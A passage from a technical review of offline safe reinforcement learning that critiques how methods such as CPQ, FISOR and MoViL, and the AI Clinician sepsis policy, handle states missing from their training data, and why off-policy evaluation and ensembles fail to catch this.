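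Suppose the walker has a cost budget of 10 and its log contains leans of up to 0.1 radians. In that range, a strong push from one hip has an expected future cost of 2 + 8 × lean, which reaches 2.8 at 0.1 radians. If the critic extends this line beyond the logged data, as ReLU networks often do, its estimate at 50 degrees (0.87 radians) is about 9, which is within the budget. If the push would actually make the robot fall and incur a cost of 40, the estimate is 31 too low.

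CPQ may have raised the estimated cost of unusual pushes to 15, but only at lean angles that appear in the log. Its effect at 50 degrees again depends on how the network extrapolates. Using several critics might not help either. If five critics estimate the cost at 8.5, 8.8, 9.0, 9.2 and 9.5, the mean plus two standard deviations is about 9.7, which is still under the limit.

### Four ways to enforce a budget

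CPQ uses its cost critic as a filter. When it trains the reward critic, it replaces the value of any next action whose estimated cost exceeds the budget with zero. It then trains the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\ a\sim\pi}\big[\mathbf 1\big(Q_c(s,a)\le\kappa\big)\,Q_r(s,a)\big],$$

where the indicator **1** is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Because the method assumes non-negative rewards, zero is a pessimistic value. But if every action in a state is over budget, they all score zero, and the objective gives no reason to prefer a minor violation to a crash. The filter also works only during training. The finished policy outputs an action without consulting the cost critic.

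Instead of using the usual kind of cost critic, COptiDICE, by Lee and colleagues, learns a weight for each logged state-action pair. The weight is the ratio of how often the new policy should encounter that pair to how often the behaviour policy did. The weighted average of the logged costs then estimates the new policy's cost. To guard against sampling error, the method shifts emphasis among the log entries, within a set limit, to make this average as high as possible. It treats the result as an upper bound on the cost and constrains that bound to the budget. An unlogged state has no entry to weight, so it can't raise the estimate or the upper bound.

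A policy that stays close to logged data can break a safety limit if the policy that produced the data also broke it. The COptiDICE paper shows this in an experiment on 10,000 small random environments with a cost limit of 0.1. When the behaviour policy's cost was 0.11, imitation and a pessimistic method that stays near the data both broke the limit severely. COptiDICE generally met the limit, but only when it used the upper bound on cost.

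In *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) treat the problem as sequence prediction. Their constrained decision transformer (CDT) predicts the next action from recent states and actions, the reward still to earn and the cost still allowed. If the targets are 80 reward and 10 cost, a step with a reward of 2 and a cost of 1 changes these inputs to 78 and 9. Some pairs of targets cannot both be met, so the researchers add copies of safe logged runs labelled with impossible reward targets, which teaches the network to prioritize the cost target. Without these copies, the average cost on five tasks rose from 0.72 to 1.54 times the limit.

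CDT avoids the errors of a cost critic, but once a run exceeds its cost limit, the algorithm as described gives the network a negative value for the remaining allowed cost. Logged costs are never negative, so no training example contains such a value, and the policy has to extrapolate when caution is most important.

FISOR, the method from Zheng and colleagues, drops the average budget and aims for no violations. It classifies a state as *feasible* if some policy could avoid every future violation from there. In feasible states, the policy imitates logged actions that keep it in feasible states, favouring those with high reward. In infeasible states, it ignores reward and favours the logged actions that lead to the least severe violation, such as braking when a car can no longer avoid a hazard. When the policy runs, it samples 16 actions and takes the one with the lowest estimated violation.

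When Zheng and colleagues removed FISOR's rule for infeasible states, the average cost exceeded the limit on five of six car tasks, rising from 0.33 to 5.46 times the limit on one of them. Infeasible states can still be familiar, however. A log with many crashes contains plenty of them, and FISOR can learn from them how to limit the damage. In a state missing from the log, it has to extrapolate both whether the state is feasible and which action to take.

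Designers can also penalise a policy for leaving the data. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for sepsis treatment that trains a classifier to recognise states and actions outside the dataset. The method penalises each such step and sets a separate limit on the total penalty. The policy learns in a simulated model, where its runs can leave the data, so the penalty covers states as well as actions. Like MOReL's HALT state, the penalty discourages the policy from leaving the data but doesn't teach it what to do once it has left.

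### How often policies exceed the limit

Liu and colleagues' benchmark, DSRL, contains over 75,000 logged runs from 38 tasks, in which simulated robots avoid hazards or obey speed limits and cars drive through traffic. Its main measure is *normalised cost*, the average cost of a run divided by the budget, so a value above 1 is a violation. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the standard budgets as 10, 20 and 40 for some tasks and 20, 40 and 80 for others.

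The table shows how many tasks each method exceeded the safety limit on in three papers. The most recent paper, *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), introduces a method called MoViL. Zheng and colleagues used tighter limits of 5 and 10, and Wang and Zhang used 10 throughout. BCQ-Lag is BCQ with a cost multiplier.

| Method | Liu and colleagues, 23 tasks | Zheng and colleagues, 26 tasks | Wang and Zhang, 17 tasks |
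|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all runs | 17 | 26 | – |
| Imitation of safe runs only | 4 | – | – |
| BCQ-Lag | 16 | 26 | 15 |
| COptiDICE | 16 | 24 | – |
| CPQ | 12 | 13 | 4 |
| CDT | 10 | 18 | 11 |
| FISOR | – | 0 | 1 |
| MoViL | – | – | 0 |

In the first paper, every method designed to stay within a cost limit exceeded it more often than a policy that simply imitated the safe runs. Liu and colleagues attribute the erratic results of the Q-learning methods to inaccurate cost estimates. A low cost doesn't necessarily mean that a policy is useful, because a car that hardly moves would have a low cost and a low reward. CPQ had similar results on the driving tasks, where its cost was far below the limit but its average reward was slightly below the lowest in the benchmark's data.

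The newer methods do much better, although each paper's method has the best safety record in its own table. FISOR had a perfect record on its original 26 tasks, but *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested it on another task and measured a cost of 14.93 times the budget. That paper's own method met a budget of 10 on six of seven tasks. On an easy driving route in dense traffic, FISOR's average cost was about 1.3 in its own paper and 12.6 in Wang and Zhang's.

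Some of the comparisons are also doubtful. The four violations that Wang and Zhang list for CPQ match the figures of Zheng and colleagues to two decimal places, even though Wang and Zhang divide by a budget of 10 and Zheng and colleagues by 5. If the figures are copies, Wang and Zhang's true values would be half as large, and one of the four would not be a violation.

*CORMA* (Ni, You and colleagues, 2026) imposes two or three limits at once and reports the highest normalised cost. Its method uses a separate network for each limit to estimate how much reward is achievable within it, then combines the estimates into one target. The method met the limits in all ten task settings, while a version of CDT failed in nine. But its costs, averaged over 100 runs, were between 0.89 and 0.98, just below the limit of 1, so some individual runs very likely exceeded a limit.

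### Violations after something changes

These failures all occurred in the environments that produced the logs. Liu and colleagues say that their benchmark focuses on safety and reward rather than generalisation, and that future measures should cover environmental changes, among other things.

A change of budget is the mildest kind of shift, because the robot and its surroundings stay the same. CDT can take a new budget without retraining. In tests with budgets above any cost in the logged data, its actual cost levelled off, while a simpler imitation policy far exceeded the budget on one task. Loosening a budget is less dangerous than tightening it, though. Ni, You and colleagues tested new combinations of three limits on a drone task. CORMA stayed within all of them, but the other methods exceeded them by more as the combinations moved further from those in training.

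The closest evidence on changed dynamics comes from policies that learned by trial and error. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) found that, in a simulator of diabetes treatment, policies that met their safety limits in training frequently broke them on new patients. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) uses a harsher test for simulated robots, with extra obstacles and with masses, friction and damping outside the training range. The same tests would suit offline policies, which would have no obvious advantage, since a cost critic trained on one patient's or robot's responses reflects the old dynamics just as a reward critic does.

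Zheng and colleagues started FISOR's agent in both feasible and infeasible states in a simple navigation task. From the infeasible states, the agent first moved out of danger and then took a safe path to the goal. A cautious policy should behave this way, but the test shows recovery from danger rather than from states missing from the training data.

### Monotone Viability Learning

MoViL, published in November 2026, checks each action while the policy is running. It starts from the set 𝒦₀ of states that break no rule, then repeatedly removes states from which no action leads back into the remaining set:

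$$\mathcal K_{k+1}=\mathcal K_k\cap\{s:\text{some action leads from } s \text{ into } \mathcal K_k\}.$$

A car that is two steps from a wall and moving too fast to stop has not yet violated a safety constraint, so its state is in 𝒦₀. The state is also in 𝒦₁, because the car can stay safe for one more step, but it is not in 𝒦₂, because the car will hit the wall on the second step. States that belong to every set in this sequence are *viable*, meaning that the robot can stay safe from there indefinitely.

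Wang and Zhang approximate these sets from the log. In each round, a network learns to predict whether a logged step breaks no rule and ends in the previous set. After the last round, two further networks learn to make this prediction for individual actions, and the lower of their two outputs is the safety score Q_H. The policy itself is a simple imitator, trained on the 20% of runs with the highest reward among those with a cost of at most 10. If *a*₀ is the action it proposes, the robot executes

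$$\begin{cases}a_0 & \text{if } Q_H(s,a_0)\ge 0.99,\\[2pt] \arg\min_{a_j} Q_c(s,a_j) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The second line compares the proposed action with nine randomly altered versions of it and takes whichever of the ten has the lowest predicted cost.

In the benchmark runs, MoViL's average cost was 3% to 4% of the budget, and its average rewards were higher than FISOR's. Wang and Zhang also compared its viable sets with a precise numerical solution for a simulated car steering round an obstacle. MoViL wrongly classified 0.42% of the unsafe states as safe. The log for this test contained 200,000 steps from starting points spread across the state space, so the test is weak evidence about states far from the data.

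Much of MoViL's safety came from its imitation policy. Without any checks, that policy stayed just within the limit on average across eight tasks, which is consistent with how well safe imitation did in the original benchmark. A version that always took the candidate with the lowest predicted cost did worse than full MoViL on both reward and cost. This is a concern because MoViL relies on the same cost predictions whenever an action fails the check.

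### When no candidate is safe

The second line of MoViL's rule always produces an action, and that action doesn't have to pass the check that the rejected proposal failed. If the budget is 10 and the predicted costs of the ten candidates range from 40 to 55, the robot still executes the one at 40. That action can even be the rejected proposal itself, since it is one of the ten candidates.

The candidates may also be too similar. Their spread comes from the imitation policy and is the same in every state. If the policy proposes a throttle of 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.1, nearly all the candidates lie between 0.6 and 1. If only hard braking would prevent a collision, none of them will prevent it. FISOR is similarly limited, because its 16 actions come from a policy that imitates the log. Neither method includes a controller that takes over from the policy or an option to stop and call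 for help.

This assumes that the check detects the danger, which it may not do in an unfamiliar state. The safety score comes from networks trained only on logged steps, and such networks can give extreme probabilities far from their data. At a lean of 50 degrees, both networks could output 0.999 for a push that throws the walker to the floor. The walker would then execute the push without evaluating any alternatives. Taking the lower of the two scores helps only if the networks disagree.

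MoViL's theorem doesn't rule this out. Under its conditions, the robot can stay safe for *k* more steps from any state in the set learned in round *k*, but a later violation may still be unavoidable. Only states that remain in the set after unlimited rounds are guaranteed to be viable, and the benchmark runs used at most 100. The theorem requires deterministic transitions and predictions that are accurate to within a fixed margin at every state in the previous set, including states missing from the log. Nobody can verify that from the log alone. The theorem also applies to the sets of states, while the robot chooses its actions using separate networks that score them.

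The cost critic has the same problem. It also estimates the cost of taking the chosen action and then following the behaviour policy rather than the policy that is running. Its discount factor is 0.95, so a violation 100 steps ahead counts for only 0.6% of its full cost.

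## Sepsis treatment and confident recommendations for rare patients

A drug-dosing policy also outputs a recommendation for every patient, including patients unlike anyone in its records. The most studied example is sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Besides antibiotics, doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Too little treatment can deprive the organs of blood, but too much fluid can cause respiratory failure, and high vasopressor doses can harm the heart. No dose is safe for everyone, so a policy can't be cautious just by recommending lower doses.

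### How the AI Clinician chooses a dose

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented the best-known policy of this kind in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They used records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital, divided into four-hour steps. At each step, 48 numbers, including age, blood pressure and laboratory results, describe the patient. A clustering algorithm sorted these descriptions into 750 groups, which serve as the states. Each of the 25 possible actions pairs one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels, and the lowest level of each is zero. The only reward comes at the end and is +100 if the patient survives or −100 if the patient dies.

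Using 80% of the admissions, Komorowski and colleagues counted how often patients moved from one cluster to another after each action. They then calculated the policy with the highest expected reward under those frequencies. To keep the policy safe, they excluded actions that clinicians had rarely taken in a cluster, with a cut-off of five occurrences. Like BCQ, this restricts the policy to supported actions, but it uses a count instead of a generative network.

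The AI Clinician is a table with 750 entries, with no neural network that could extrapolate wildly. It also has no unfamiliar states, because it assigns every new patient to the cluster with the nearest centre. If three cluster centres differ only in blood pressure, at 55, 70 and 85, a patient at 52 and a patient at 30 both join the first cluster and get the same recommendation. The first patient is 3 units from the centre and the second is 25, but the output is just a dose, so the doctor can't see the difference. The rule about rare actions doesn't help, because it counts how often clinicians gave the dose to the cluster's usual members.

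### How rare a recommended treatment can be

The cut-off of five is also weak for ordinary patients. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code and found 15 clusters in which doctors had taken the recommended action at most 1% of the time.

One of these clusters appears 632 times in the training data. Its patients had mostly normal readings, and doctors usually gave them no vasopressors and 30 millilitres of fluid, about enough to keep a drip open. The policy recommended 848 millilitres and a substantial vasopressor dose. Doctors had given that treatment to six patients, all of whom survived. Of the 161 patients who received the usual treatment, 13 died.

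Scored by these outcomes alone, the rare treatment gets 100 and the usual one about 84. But if the rare treatment were only as good as the usual one, all six patients would still survive about 60% of the time. A method that allowed for sample size would probably have reversed the ranking. For example, subtracting 100/√*n* from each score, where *n* is the number of patients, lowers the rare treatment to about 59 and the usual one to about 76. The AI Clinician excludes an action seen four times but uses the score of one seen six times without any such correction.

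Ji and colleagues found the same pattern more widely. In the 100 clusters where the recommended action was rarest, doctors had taken it 1.5% of the time on average, or about six times per cluster. These clusters account for 26% of the training data, so the recommended treatment was often rare even for common types of patient.

Replying to another critique in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) wrote that the system does not suggest decisions that doctors almost never took. As evidence, they reported that doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 clusters. In the other 237 clusters, nearly a third, doctors had taken it 5% of the time or less. The 5% threshold is also low, since a doctor choosing at random among the 25 actions would take each one 4%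 of the time.

Some clusters have so little data that no action reaches the cut-off, and Ji and colleagues note that the policy then recommends no treatment. For a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing, giving nothing can be the most dangerous choice available, even though it may look cautious. This default resembles setting the walker's torques to zero in mid-stride.

A patient can also be unusual in a way that the 48 numbers don't capture. Ji and colleagues describe a man who collapsed, turned out to have advanced lung cancer, and later died of respiratory failure. When they used the model to simulate his stay under the recommended treatment, he survived in all five simulations, although adjusting fluids and vasopressors could not have treated the tumour. A test for unfamiliar states would probably have missed him too, because his recorded readings could look like those of many other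 patients.

### Too little treatment and too much

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) had already advised against relying on their model for the sickest patients. Their earlier policy used a neural network that took in the 48 numbers directly, so it could distinguish between patients whom a clustering would merge. For patients with scores over 15 on SOFA, a standard measure of organ failure, its recommendations differed from what doctors did, and mortality was not lowest when doctors' treatment matched them. The researchers attributed this to the small number of such patients.

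That network estimates how well off a patient is separately from how the treatments compare. Only the comparison affects the recommendation, so a very low estimate for a dying patient would not change the recommended dose.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, found that the policies they trained tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores. Doctors treat such patients aggressively, and many still die. The records contain almost no very sick patients who received little treatment, so the data contain no evidence against minimal treatment.

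Suppose 100 very sick patients received high doses and 60 of them died. Their average reward is −20. An untried treatment that keeps its starting estimate of 0 ranks higher than the high dose.

Removing untried actions, as the AI Clinician does, solves only part of the problem. Suppose these patients have a 40% chance of surviving with either the usual treatment or an alternative, and doctors gave the alternative to five of them. The chance that at least three survive, which would make the alternative look better, is about 32%. With five such alternatives, the chance that at least one looks better is about 85%.

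The AI Clinician seems to err in the opposite direction. Ji and colleagues examined 100 clusters. The usual treatment included no vasopressors in 99 of them, but the policy recommended vasopressors in 87, often in large doses. In a second database of 79,073 admissions, Komorowski and colleagues found that following the policy would have raised the share of time on vasopressors from 17% to 30%. They interpret this as evidence that doctors often give too little of these drugs. Ji and colleagues suspect that small samples explain many of the high doses.

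A policy's recommendations also depend on which treatments it can choose from. When Gottesman and colleagues trained a policy that could only decide when to put a patient on a breathing tube, it recommended the tube noticeably more often than doctors used one. The excess disappeared when they added fluids and vasopressors as options. The policy had apparently learned which patients needed more care, and the tube was the only care it could recommend. So a developer can't correct these policies by making all of them more or less aggressive.

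Gottesman and colleagues also tested how much the recommendations depend on the clustering. They sorted patients into 100 clusters, trained a policy, and repeated this four times with different random starting points for the clustering. The later policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%. These policies were not the AI Clinician, and some of the disagreement may be harmless, since two neighbouring doses can be almost equally good. But a doctor who saw only one of these policies would get a single definite dose, with no indication that another random start would probably have given a different one.

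### A disputed reconstruction

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) wrote *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, the critique that prompted the reply. They could not get the original code at the time, so they built their own version. They used time steps of one hour instead of four, and 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. These patients were sicker than those in the original study, and 40% of them died.

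Jeter and colleagues' main example is one patient whose average blood pressure was below the recommended minimum of 65 for much of a 15-hour period. Their policy recommended no treatment during that time, although its estimated value was well above that of the real doctors' decisions. They conclude that the policy had not learned to connect low blood pressure with the need for treatment.

Komorowski and colleagues replied that one patient's case, using a different model, is not evidence about theirs. They also noted that the patient's real doctors had tolerated a blood pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressors, which suggests unusual circumstances. Jeter and colleagues had also included only patients who received both treatments, which removed many of the cases where the hard decision is whether to start treatment at all.

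These objections are fair. The reconstruction shows that a policy trained in a similar way can ignore a dangerous state and still score well, but it doesn't show that the AI Clinician does so. Jeter and colleagues also partly misdescribe the original method when they say that its training gave most weight to cases in which the policy agreed with doctors and the patient did well. Komorowski and colleagues used that kind of weighting to score their policies and choose among them, not to calculate the doses.

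To show that their model fits the data, Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million patient stays under the doctors' usual decisions. The simulated mortality was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the records, and the average length of stay also matched closely. But these averages can hide large errors. Ji and colleagues rebuilt the model and found that it produced far too many short stays, partly because the data processing treats a stay still going on after 20 steps as if the patient had just been discharged. Among simulated patients who survived and went home, 53% were still on vasopressors in their last four hours, compared with 5% in the training data.

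### Counting hazardous doses

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) took a more direct approach in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. The team, which included three of the AI Clinician's developers, defined four hazardous choices with experts' help, then counted how often doctors made them and how often the AI Clinician would have recommended them. The table gives the doctors' figures, out of 984,269 decision points.

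| Hazardous choice | Decision points where it could occur | Times doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no fluid and no vasopressors, despite very low blood pressure | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| Maximum vasopressors, despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2,986 (3%) |
| No fluid, despite low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| Maximum fluid, despite normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

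Doctors made at least one of these hazardous choices at 21,489 decision points, and the AI Clinician recommended one at 20,079, about 7% fewer. Festor and colleagues then retrained it with a 30-point penalty for each hazardous choice. This lowered the count to 18,929, or 12% below the doctors' figure.

This is evidence in the AI Clinician's favour, since it did better than doctors by a standard that doesn't depend on its own value estimates. But the doctors' choices may often have been reasonable. Festor and colleagues suggest that some patients tolerated low blood pressure well, and that some dying patients, from whom doctors had deliberately withheld treatment, remained in the data despite attempts to exclude them.

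The evidence is weakest for the rarest situation, which accounts for 661 decision points, or 0.07% of the total. The difference between the AI Clinician and the doctors in that situation was not statistically significant. With so few cases and a hazard rate near 54%, the two rates would have to differ by more than five percentage points for a standard test to detect the difference. For the 29,089 cases of very low blood pressure, a difference of less than one point would be enough. Both thresholds are optimistic because they were calculated as if the decision points were independent, when many come from the same patients.

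Festor and colleagues also counted the hazards in their training data, so the patients were not new to the policy. The clusters may partly explain why many hazards remained after retraining. A policy that gives one dose to a whole cluster can't follow a rule about blood pressure if the cluster contains patients on both sides of the limit. A separate check on each patient's blood pressure could enforce such a rule, but only for hazards that someone has listed in advance.

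### Why off-policy evaluation can't settle the question

The obvious test would be to treat patients as the policy recommends and see how many survive. Since that would be unethical without good evidence beforehand, researchers rely on *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates how well a new policy would do from data gathered under a different one. The usual method, importance sampling, gives each patient in the records a weight:

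$$w=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

Here *aₜ* is what the doctor did at step *t*, π_e is the new policy being evaluated, and π_b is the doctors' policy, estimated from the records. Patients whose doctors acted as the new policy would have get large weights, and the weighted outcomes give the new policy's estimated value.

If the policy recommends exactly one action in each state, a single disagreement with the doctor makes the whole product zero. If they agree half the time at each step, a patient who stays for four steps has a 1 in 16 chance of counting, and one who stays for 13 steps has about a 1 in 8,000 chance.

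Gottesman and colleagues measured the effect with a 750-cluster model and 3,855 test patients. On average, only 25 patients had a non-zero weight. Their stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action could be evaluated on only 167 patients. If a rare condition affects 1% of patients, a sample of 25 would contain an average of 0.25 patients with that condition. The true number is probably even lower, because complicated cases tend to involve long stays and unusual decisions.

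Komorowski and colleagues reduced this problem by evaluating a slightly randomised version of their policy, which takes the recommended action 99% of the time and divides the other 1% among the remaining 24 actions. Patients whose doctors disagreed with the policy then still count, but with very little weight. If the doctors' actions were equally common in the records, one disagreement cuts a patient's weight by a factor of about 2,400.

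The selection also favours healthy patients. In many of these evaluations, a policy of never giving drugs scores higher than real doctors, because the only patients who match it are those who never needed treatment. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues agree with this explanation but deny that it affects the AI Clinician, arguing that a system biased towards untreated patients would mostly recommend no drugs. This argument doesn't work because the bias is in the scoring, so a policy that recommends plenty of drugs can still get its score mainly from short, simple stays.

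The AI Clinician's scores look too good. In the second database, its estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. The discount factor is 0.99, so if stays lasted about 14 steps, as they did in the Boston data, guaranteed survival would be worth about 87. By this rough calculation, the doctors' score corresponds to a mortality of about 17%, close to the actual 16.4%, while the AI Clinician's corresponds to less than 2%. It's hard to believe that better doses of two treatments would prevent about nine in ten deaths. Festor and colleagues report an even higher estimate for the original policy on their data, 99.5 out of 100.

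Komorowski and colleagues also built 500 versions of the policy and kept the one with the best lower confidence bound, which tends to select a policy whose estimate is high by chance. Testing it on the second database partly guards against this. But when they kept one policy fixed and varied the clustering used to estimate the doctors' behaviour, the policy's lower bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound only 66% of the time.

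Their other main evidence is that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues tested this kind of comparison with a policy that chose doses at random and another that never treated anyone. Like their trained policy, both showed the lowest mortality where doctors and policy agreed, and for vasopressors the three mortality curves were indistinguishable. Sicker patients get higher doses and die more often, and most of the dose levels are so close to zero that almost any policy seems to match the doctors when patients are doing well.

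Better statistics could reduce the noise in these estimates, but they can't replace missing data on rare patients. If no doctor ever gave the recommended dose to a similar patient, the records contain no outcome to reweight. A model can predict the outcome, but that prediction comes from the same sparse data as the recommendation.

### Marking treatments that doctors rarely gave

In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) describe a system that shows the doctor which doses are accepted, rejected or unobserved, instead of recommending a single dose. A dose is unobserved if no doctor in the records gave it to a patient in that state. To classify the other doses, they resampled the patients 100 times, retrained the policy each time and rejected any dose whose value was clearly below that of the best dose.

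This is an improvement because a doctor can see when the data contain nothing about a treatment. If the dose with the highest estimated value has a very uncertain estimate, the accepted range widens and leaves more to the doctor's judgement, although the system doesn't learn when to hand the decision over. Its recommendations are still quite confident, though. With rewards based only on survival, it rated 69.9% of the doctors' actual decisions as worse than its own choice, with 99% confidence.

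Resampling can also miss the uncertainty that comes from a small sample. In the AI Clinician's data, the six patients who received the rare aggressive treatment all survived, so resampling them never produces a death. Liu and colleagues note that similar outcomes lead to low estimated uncertainty and that the method can't detect coincidences in the original sample, so luck in a few patients can look like a reliable result.

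They also explain why such policies can be biased against aggressive treatment. Suppose a cluster contains 80 mildly ill patients who got no vasopressors and 20 severely ill patients who did, and that 5% of the first group and 40% of the second died. A policy that can't distinguish the two groups will associate vasopressors with death and recommend none for anyone in the cluster, which harms the severely ill minority. To reduce this bias, Liu and colleagues formed their 200 clusters using the combinations of measurements most closely related to treatments and outcomes. This made patients within a cluster more alike, but some mixing remained.

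The system warns about unfamiliar actions but not about unfamiliar states. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it still assigns an outlier to the nearest cluster, even if most of the cluster's members are very different. It then shows that cluster's accepted range as usual. They add that a neural network would probably do no better in such sparse regions, because it would also be outside its training data.

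### Keeping simulated patients within the data

Yan and colleagues tested their penalty for unfamiliar states and actions on 18,923 sepsis stays from the same Boston database, using 13 measurements that change over time and continuous doses. They also set limits based on medical knowledge, such as keeping oxygen saturation at 92% or above.

CQL is arguably not enough for medicine, because a series of individually familiar doses can still lead a patient into an unfamiliar condition. Maps of the simulated patients' states support this. Under CQL, many states fell outside the recorded ones, and adding the penalty kept them much closer.

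The difference was greatest for policies trained entirely in a learned model of the patients. Without the penalty, one such policy agreed with doctors on almost none of its decisions, and its fluid doses changed about 76 times as much from one step to the next as the doctors' did. With the penalty, agreement rose to 55% and the doses changed about as much as the doctors' did. This suggests the unpenalised policy had been exploiting errors in the model.

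Yan and colleagues estimate a mortality of 1.4% for that policy with the penalty, compared with 6.3% under standard care. No patient has received the treatments it recommends, so this estimate has the same weaknesses as the AI Clinician's. The penalty didn't always lower estimated mortality. Adding it to CQL raised the estimate from 4.9% to 5.5%, though the 4.9% estimate may have been less reliable because more of it came from states outside the data.

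Under their theorem, a policy that meets the limit stays within the data for a chosen number of steps, with high probability. But the limit applies to an average over all patients. If one patient in a thousand arrives in a condition that the records don't cover, the policy can meet the limit whatever it recommends for that patient. Yan and colleagues say their method works entirely in training, unlike systems that correct actions while a policy is running. The finished policy outputs a dose without checking whether the patient resembles anyone in the data.

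### Two studies from 2026

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) avoids the noise of off-policy evaluation by using a published sepsis model, built from about 17,000 patient records in the style of the AI Clinician. The model lists the probability of every change in a patient's condition, so a program called a model checker can calculate a policy's exact survival rate within the model.

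Gross trained a policy that achieved the highest survival rate possible in this model, then removed its inputs one at a time to see which affected its decisions. The policy relied mainly on the doses the patient had already received, not on changes in the patient's condition. Gross suggests that it may have learned to continue a pattern of doses, which could fail outside the training data. A patient who suddenly got worse would be at obvious risk. The survival rate did not reveal this weakness, and it is exact only within the model, whose probabilities are as uncertain as the records behind them.

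Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, adds a penalty for unfamiliarity to IQL. For each logged combination of state and action, the method measures the average distance to its ten nearest neighbours in the log. The closest 30% get no penalty. For the rest, it converts the distance into a score *U* and subtracts

$$\lambda\left(2-\frac{1.5}{1+U}\right)U$$

from the reward, where λ sets the overall strength. At *U* = 1 the penalty is 1.25λ, and at *U* = 3 it is about 4.9λ, so it grows faster than the distance.

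On the sepsis data, the new policy agreed with doctors less often than plain IQL overall (64% compared with 69%), but more often in the last steps of a stay (86% compared with 75%). Wanjari reports that the policy concentrated its choices on fewer actions and treats this as a sign of confidence. None of these results measures whether patients would do better, and a more concentrated choice can be just as wrong, as the softmax examples showed.

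The penalty can make rare treatments less attractive for ordinary patients. But when a patient's measurements are far from everyone else's, every recorded treatment is far from its neighbours and gets a similar penalty, so the ranking of treatments may hardly change. The method also calculates the penalties before training begins, and only for combinations of patient condition and treatment in the log. Measuring the same distance for a new patient's condition would take one search through the stored records, but the finished policy recommends a dose without running that search.

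## Detecting unfamiliar states and switching to a fallback controller

If a sepsis system ran that search for each new patient, it could use the distance to the nearest records as a warning. It would also need a threshold for that distance, a switch that overrides the policy when the distance exceeds it, and a safer fallback. Engineers can add this safeguard to any conservative method because it leaves the trained policy unchanged, but it fails if any one of its parts fails.

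The choice of fallback controller matters as much as detecting the unfamiliar state, and the fallback should not share the weaknesses of the policy it replaces. Monotone Viability Learning, for example, falls back on the lowest-cost action, but another network trained on the same log chooses that action, and that network may have the same weaknesses.

### Disagreement among Q-functions

Many offline methods already train several Q-networks, so the standard deviation of their estimates is a convenient score for detecting unfamiliar states. For example, five estimates of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 give a score of about 14. RORL uses the same standard deviation as a penalty during training.

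But the networks can agree for the wrong reason. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) compares two ways of training them. With independent targets, each network learns from its own estimate for the next state. With shared targets, which SAC-N uses, all the networks learn from a single pessimistic value, such as the lowest of their estimates.

Suppose a familiar state A leads, with no reward on the way, to a state B in a gap in the data, and the five networks value B at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. If each network trains on an independent target, using its own estimate of B, then at γ = 0.99 their values for A range from 9.9 to 49.5, and they disagree about A almost as much as about B. If they all train on the shared minimum instead, all five learn to value A at 9.9. That may be suitably pessimistic for training, but the networks no longer disagree about A, so their disagreement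 can't be used there to detect that the robot is one step from leaving the data.

Ghasemipour and colleagues tested this on a line running from −1 to 1, with a reward near the right-hand end. They deleted all data between −0.33 and 0.33 and evaluated a policy that always moves right by 0.1. Predictions from independently trained networks differed more to the left of the gap, where data were plentiful but the policy was about to cross the gap, than to the right. The disagreement therefore reflected where the policy was going, as a warning should.

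Shared targets can reverse the intended pessimism. Lowering the target at one point can raise a network's extrapolated estimate at another, and these increases can accumulate over repeated updates. In 221 of 1,000 small simulations with linear models, the intended penalty became a bonus for at least one state-action pair.

Training the networks independently doesn't guarantee a useful score. They share the same architecture and data and differ only in their initial weights, so they may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. In one series of tests on the line, the disagreement shrank as the networks got wider, although the data and the gap stayed the same. Ghasemipour and colleagues also found that ensembles could need an additional CQL-style penalty when the log was narrow, as with purely expert data. They suggest that networks trained without examples of poor actions can't predict the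 range of values those actions might have.

Another difficulty is that training 64 separate networks ran at about a ninth of the speed of training one. Ensembles that share most of their weights need less computation, but they failed with most settings on the AntMaze tasks. Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2026) say in *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* that their shared-weight design measures uncertainty as well as separate networks do. But it trains every member on the same target, the lowest estimate, and good benchmark scores for the resulting policy don't show that disagreement between members would detect unfamiliar states.

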